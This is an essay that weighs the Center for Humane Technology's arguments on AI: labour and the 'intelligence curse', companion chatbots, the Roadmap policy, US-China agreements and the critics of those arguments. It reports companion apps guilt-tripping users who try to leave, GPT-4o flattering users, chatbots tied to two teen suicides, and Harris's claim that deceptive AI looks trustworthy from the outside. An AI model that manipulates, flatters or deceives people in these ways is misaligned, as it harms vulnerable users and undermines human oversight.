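On *Making Sense* he also argued that AI companies must be planning to replace human labor, a market he put at $50 trillion, because they have raised and borrowed more money than $20 subscriptions or advertising could ever pay back. But he left out the large possibility that employers will pay well for AI that makes their existing staff more productive. And even if investors hope AI will replace workers, that doesn't mean it will be able to.

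He worries most about what happens to people's political power once the economy no longer needs them. He borrows an idea that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Economists use the term "resource curse" for what can happen when a poor country finds oil or diamonds. The government gets its money from the resource, so it spends on extraction and neglects its people, whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

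Harris argues that if AI produced 50% or 70% of economic growth, a government would have less reason to pay for schools and health care, and companies that needed no workers would have no reason to fear a strike. People would lose their income and, with it, the power to demand a share of the new wealth. Raskin makes the same argument and says that educating people would become a kind of charity. Harris told Bartlett that people should therefore use their political power while they still have it.

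Political scientists disagree about the resource curse, which both men treat as settled. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments captured profits that foreign companies had kept.

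If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Private companies collect the profits from AI, so a government that wanted to live off those profits would first have to tax them. Harris doubts that governments could do this once the companies are rich enough to have more influence than voters. That is a serious worry, but it is different from the worry that a state will no longer need its citizens. Harris also accepts that institutions can prevent the curse, citing Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Alaska's payments to residents.

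The evidence that AI can do paid work has grown quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and found that the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). People who dismissed Harris's warning in 2025 because AI agents failed at nearly every real project now have good reason to reconsider.

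The index still doesn't measure unemployment. Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the projects, so a client would have to pay someone to find out which ones. Most jobs also involve more than a series of separate projects with clear instructions.

Harris told Bartlett that Stanford researchers had found a 13% job loss among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records and found that employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. This relative decline is a worrying sign for people starting out, but it does not mean that 13% of them lost their jobs.

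Workers' share of income is more relevant to the intelligence curse. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Harris would expect this decline, but it began around 2000, long before ChatGPT, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies. The United States may be moving in the direction Harris describes, but employees still earn about half of all income, so the government depends heavily on them and the country is far from the condition his argument requires.

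### Chatbots and the competition for attachment

Harris and Raskin predicted a "race to intimacy" in *The AI Dilemma*. Barcay has developed that idea in his work on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. He thinks chatbots compete for attachment the way social media competed for attention. In May 2025 he discussed the problem with Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT in the episode *Echo Chambers of One*. CHT's introduction described companion bots as platforms designed to maximize engagement and said their makers could choose a different design.

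Harris told Bartlett that a chatbot that knows more about you can give more personal answers, so you have a reason to keep confiding in it and less reason to switch to a competitor. The company gains, he said, if you grow closer to its product, even if you drift away from other people. Raskin and Harris have added that children are valuable users long before they can pay, because they may stay for life and their conversations help train the next model.

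There is direct evidence that some companies do this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In roughly four out of ten cases, the app tried to keep the person there, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving. Social media companies also aim to keep people on their apps.

General chatbots are a more mixed case. Harris says that in late 2025 he was getting about ten emails a week from people who had come to believe, after long conversations with a flattering chatbot, that they had solved physics or woken a conscious machine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model, and it later explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. The company had an incentive to flatter users, but the release also embarrassed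 it, and it withdrew the update within days.

Harris exaggerates how common these relationships are. He told both Bartlett and Sam Harris that therapy had become the number one use of ChatGPT, citing a Harvard Business Review study. That study, by Marc Zao-Sanders, ranked uses of generative AI from posts in online forums, where people are more likely to share a moving story than a routine request such as fixing a spreadsheet. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified actual conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Some 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even that share amounts to a large number of messages.

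Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 404 Media reported in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

The survey can't show whether chatbots made the young people lonely. As with social media, people who were already struggling may be the ones who turn to chatbots, and something else, such as moving to a new town, could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI had not replaced every friend. But a survey taken once can't show whether those friendships were getting weaker.

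Maes and Pataranutaporn ran into the same difficulty in an experiment with Cathy Mengying Fang and other colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most were lonelier and spent less time with others. But participants chose how long to chat, so the experiment could not show that heavy use was the cause. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and another group of colleagues found that talking to a companion app made people feel less lonely, at least for a while. The findings could both be true, since a chatbot may relieve loneliness at first and still lead people to spend less time with others later.

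### Where the hosts differ

The three men share most of these worries but emphasize different ones. Harris talks most about control, and says that if the United States and China race to build AI they cannot govern, "AI will win." Raskin shares that fear, but on Masters of Scale he talked more about the power that a winning company or country would gain over everyone else. He also sounds more attached to the technology, which he uses to study the calls of crows.

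Raskin bluntly tells users of AI companions, "Do not form a relationship." Harris would accept chatbots that offer limited kinds of therapy and send people back to their families or a human therapist. Barcay's discussion with the MIT researchers was mostly about chatbot designers and what they could build instead.

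## What the hosts want done, and who disagrees

If incentives drive the AI race, somebody has to change what the companies gain and lose, because good intentions inside them won't end the race. Harris explained his thinking on this in a TED talk on April 9, 2025, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*.

He described two ways of distributing AI's power. In the first, which he calls "let it rip," developers publish their models, and every business, laboratory and 16-year-old can use them. He expects this to end in chaos, with deepfakes everywhere and many more people able to hack computers or misuse biology. In the second, which he calls "lock it down," a few companies or governments keep AI under tight control. He expects this to end in dystopia, and asked whom the audience would trust with a million times more power and wealth than anyone else.

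Harris's "narrow path" runs between chaos and dystopia, and on it "power is matched with responsibility at every level." This standard for judging policies is hard to meet because a remedy for chaos can make dystopia more likely. A government that limits who may train powerful models must monitor chips and data centers, which gives it some of the power Harris fears. The first steps he proposed were modest. To guard against chaos, he wanted to restrict AI companions for children and make developers liable for harm. To guard against dystopia, he wanted to limit mass surveillance and protect whistleblowers, some of whom had given up millions of dollars in stock options to speak.

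Harris also argued that the present course is a choice. People who believe somebody will build dangerous AI anyway decide to build it first, and so make their prediction come true. He would rather they called a change of course "really difficult," because that at least gives them a reason to look for one. He cited as precedents the nuclear test ban, limits on editing the genes of human embryos, and the repair of the ozone layer.

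These precedents are less encouraging than he suggests. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, when manufacturers already expected substitutes. The 1963 test ban covered explosions that other countries could detect from far away, but the superpowers went on testing underground and building warheads. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite wide opposition among his colleagues, and China imprisoned him. Limits hold best when violations are easy to detect and complying requires little sacrifice, and it isn't clear that either is true of AI.

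### The AI Roadmap and the chatbot lawsuits

CHT published a more detailed program, *The AI Roadmap*, in the spring of 2026. It has seven principles, each with proposals for norms, laws and product design. In Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, its policy director, Camille Carlton, and senior policy analyst, Pete Furlong, explained four of them:

- Companies should answer for the harm their products do.
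- AI should respect people's humanity and not exploit it.
- AI should help people work, not replace them.
- Companies should demonstrate that a product is safe, and be open about what it can do, before they release it.

Carlton also wants AI to strengthen democracy instead of concentrating power, and wants strict legal limits on how companies build and use it.

Furlong used accountability to show how norms, law and design fit together. The norm is that AI is a product whose maker is responsible for harm caused by its design. The law could be the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would define AI as a product. A company that could lose in court would then have a reason to make its design safer, as people expect carmakers to do with seatbelts and airbags. A chatbot company might remove some of the features Carlton described, such as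 an invented life story or a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes.

CHT has worked on two lawsuits of this kind. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the Setzer case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Carlton called this argument a step toward legal personhood for AI, after which a company could tell a victim to sue the chatbot. Her claim goes too far. As she acknowledged, the company relied on the rights of listeners, and people can have a right to hear something even if its source has no rights.

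In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Lawsuits can address harms that leave somebody able to sue, but they are much less useful against loss of control, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The Roadmap relies on independent testing before release, audits and whistleblower protection to address that danger. In the same episode, Harris proposed a set of laws named after films. His "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that people can control it. But Harris has also argued that a trustworthy AI and a deceptive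 one would look identical from the outside. If he is right, no current model could pass, so the law would effectively ban them all from sensitive infrastructure.

### Persuading everyone at once

Harris and Raskin think politicians will act only when people know that others are worried too. An engineer who is privately alarmed but thinks her competitors are not has little reason to slow down. If she and her competitors all know that the others are alarmed, which game theorists call common knowledge, any of them can propose a slowdown without looking foolish or weak.

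The hosts hope to create it with *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in US theaters on March 27, 2026. The filmmaker Daniel Roher started work on the film when he was about to become a father, and interviewed AI executives, researchers and critics, including Harris. Harris said the film leaves open how to steer toward a better future, and he introduced the Roadmap as a way to begin.

In October he brought up *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched on a single night in 1983. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed." People watch Roher's film at different times, in theaters or by streaming, so they can't easily tell how many others have seen it.

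Harris also made the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a conversation with Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning. Center for Humane Technology published their conversation in *The Race to Build God* (2026). Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI that is safe by design. This AI would predict and explain without having goals of its own, and it could estimate whether another system's next action was likely to cause harm.

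CHT wrote in the episode notes that there may be no way to "nudge" or regulate companies toward better incentives. This is an odd admission, because CHT's own Roadmap depends on changing those incentives. Bengio's project could help even if regulation fails, but only if his safe system is useful enough that companies choose it over a more dangerous one.

Harris thought the Davos audience was more receptive than a year earlier because "now we have the receipts," according to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript. He got a detail of that evidence wrong, speaking of Meta's chatbots and eight-year-olds when the testers had posed as 13-year-olds. The center also noted that nobody could strictly verify his figure of about $150 million in 2025 funding for AI safety organizations.

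In its notes to a September 2026 episode, the Center for Humane Technology asked listeners to sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration came out that March and has more than 900 individual signatories, including Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. It also calls for off-switches, a ban on systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

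In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Respondents don't have to live with the consequences of a poll answer, and they might answer differently if prohibition meant falling behind China. Still, politicians have noticed. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon and Bernie Sanders both called for stronger oversight at a Pro-Human Assembly in September, and that Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

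On October 11, 2026, Harris and Raskin joined 15 world leaders at Höfði House in Reykjavik, forty years to the day after Reagan and Gorbachev met there. The next day, President Halla Tómasdóttir of Iceland, President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed *A Call from Reykjavík* (2026), a statement of principle that asks people with power over the future "to lead with responsibility." CHT compares it with the 1986 summit, which ended without a deal but led to a treaty on nuclear missiles a year later. But Reagan and Gorbachev commanded the weapons they discussed, while neither Iceland nor Slovenia is home to a leading AI company.

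### Can an agreement stop the race?

Ben Buchanan thinks the United States has to stay ahead in AI. He advised President Biden on AI, helped write the first controls on exports of AI chips to China, and took part in the first US-China talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024. In *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), he and Tantum Collins argue that open societies must win the AI race against closed ones to avoid the worst outcomes. He made the case on *Your Undivided Attention* on November 12, 2026, where he told the hosts that he preferred the word "competition" and that his book did not call it a race. The Center for Humane Technology found that the book does call it a race several times.

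There is a strong case for his position. Advanced AI could give a government enormous power to spy, hack and fight, and a government that has to face courts and voters is less likely to abuse it. A year's lead also lets a country spend some months on safety tests without being overtaken, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival. And as long as neither country can check what the other is training, the one that keeps its side of an agreement may lose.

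The hosts answer with game theory in the Your Undivided Attention episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* Harris says cooperation becomes the rational choice if everyone can see that the race ends in disaster for all.

This is only partly right. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, and a race between them would destroy both. If one races, the other does better to hold back, because defeat is better than destruction. But if one holds back, the other may still be tempted to race, hoping to win alone and manage the technology carefully. Holding back is the best choice in both cases only if even a lone winner would lose control. So Washington and Beijing would have to believe that even a careful winner would fail, as well as fear a reckless race. Buchanan's strategy depends on a careful winner succeeding.

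The United States and China have put little about AI in writing. In November 2024 both governments published accounts of a meeting at which Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). After a Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

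After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. The two governments now have a way to talk, but there is no known written limit on what either may build.

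The companies have been inconsistent too. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. OpenAI shelved a model that month after it fell short in safety tests. But by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models.

A treaty would need inspectors, a problem Harris discussed in a June 2026 episode with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security. CHT argued in its introduction to the episode that nuclear agreements became possible once engineers had built ways to count warheads and measure enriched uranium, and that an AI agreement would need similar tools. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but it is harder to find out what the chips are doing without exposing company or military secrets.

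A small agreement would be a good test. If the two countries let each other inspect a few large data centers and kept to the terms for several years, Buchanan's side would have less reason to distrust a larger treaty. If either country cheated, the hosts would have to explain why it would keep to a larger treaty, with more at stake.

### What would a slowdown cost?

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks slowing AI kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder." The language is extreme, but the argument is serious. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, and if advanced AI would cure it, every year of delay could lead to that many deaths.

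The ten million people who die of cancer each year are about 0.12% of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. That reduction is small, but the reduction needed grows with each year of delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and cure cancer at once, that delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points.

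Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily accept that trade. Even removing all of the risk would not be enough for the superforecasters who put it at 0.38% in 2022. The calculation favors delay by leaving out other diseases, and favors speed by leaving out future generations.

The hosts reply that slowing the race to superintelligence doesn't have to slow medicine. They interviewed Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, about AI and cancer. Her institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so she isn't neutral, but she is right that more intelligence won't cure cancer by itself, because researchers also need good data on patients and have to run trials. Specialized tools can already help with the science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal, and it can't plan, write code or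 threaten anyone.

Clinical trials take time because doctors have to wait and see what happens to patients, and a more capable AI model can't shorten that wait. But Andreessen's side has a good argument that AI could help more drugs succeed in trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. If general AI models picked better candidates and two in ten succeeded, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials. To find out what patients would lose in a slowdown, researchers could compare the success rates of drugs developed with the most advanced general models and those developed with specialized tools.

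The hosts have been willing to talk to people who want to move faster. Raskin went on the podcast of Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, and CHT shared the conversation with its own listeners in *FEED DROP*. The hosts are less fair to such people when those people are absent. CHT introduced an October 2026 episode on transhumanism by describing a philosophy that treats the suffering of people today as "a rounding error." Andreessen's argument, however, is about people who are dying today. In the same episode, Harris called the writer Daniel Faggella an accelerationist, and CHT had to explain that Faggella strongly advocates slowing AI down.

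### Does talk of catastrophe help the companies?

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think the hosts and the accelerationists make the same mistake. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who promise a machine utopia and those who fear a machine apocalypse both assume that thinking machines are coming. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and consider "AI" a marketing term. In their view, a warning that a product could end humanity also advertises its power, and distracts from the low-paid workers who label the data, the writers whose work companies take, and the people whose benefits or medical care depend on unreliable software.

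*The AI Doc* is open to this criticism. Democracy Now! wrote in its summary that the executives, researchers and critics in the film "all voice similar concerns." Harris and Raskin want that kind of agreement. Bender and Hanna would ask how the executives benefit from it, since a chief executive's fear of his own product also makes him seem worth investing in. Raskin praised the film for arguing that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks, which is close to what Bender and Hanna mean by hype.

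The critics are less convincing when they dismiss the technology. In about a year, AI agents went from failing at nearly every real freelance project to doing acceptable work on many of them. That is a serious matter for freelancers, even if the technology is called a text extruder. But the critics' question about who gains from the fear doesn't depend on the technology being weak, and it is still a good one.

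*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tests the charge of distraction through experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. The experiments measured what readers thought after seeing headlines, so they can't show how senators divide their limited time.

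CHT's own record counts against the charge. It has supported the families' lawsuits, and in 2026 the podcast devoted episodes to police surveillance, jobs and the safety of chatbots for children. People can want chatbot companies held responsible for harm to children without believing that superintelligence is near. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, took a position that Bender and Hanna might share. In a statement published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, its technology institute supported the spirit of the principles but insisted that people recognize the technology's limits and refuse to treat its adoption as inevitable.
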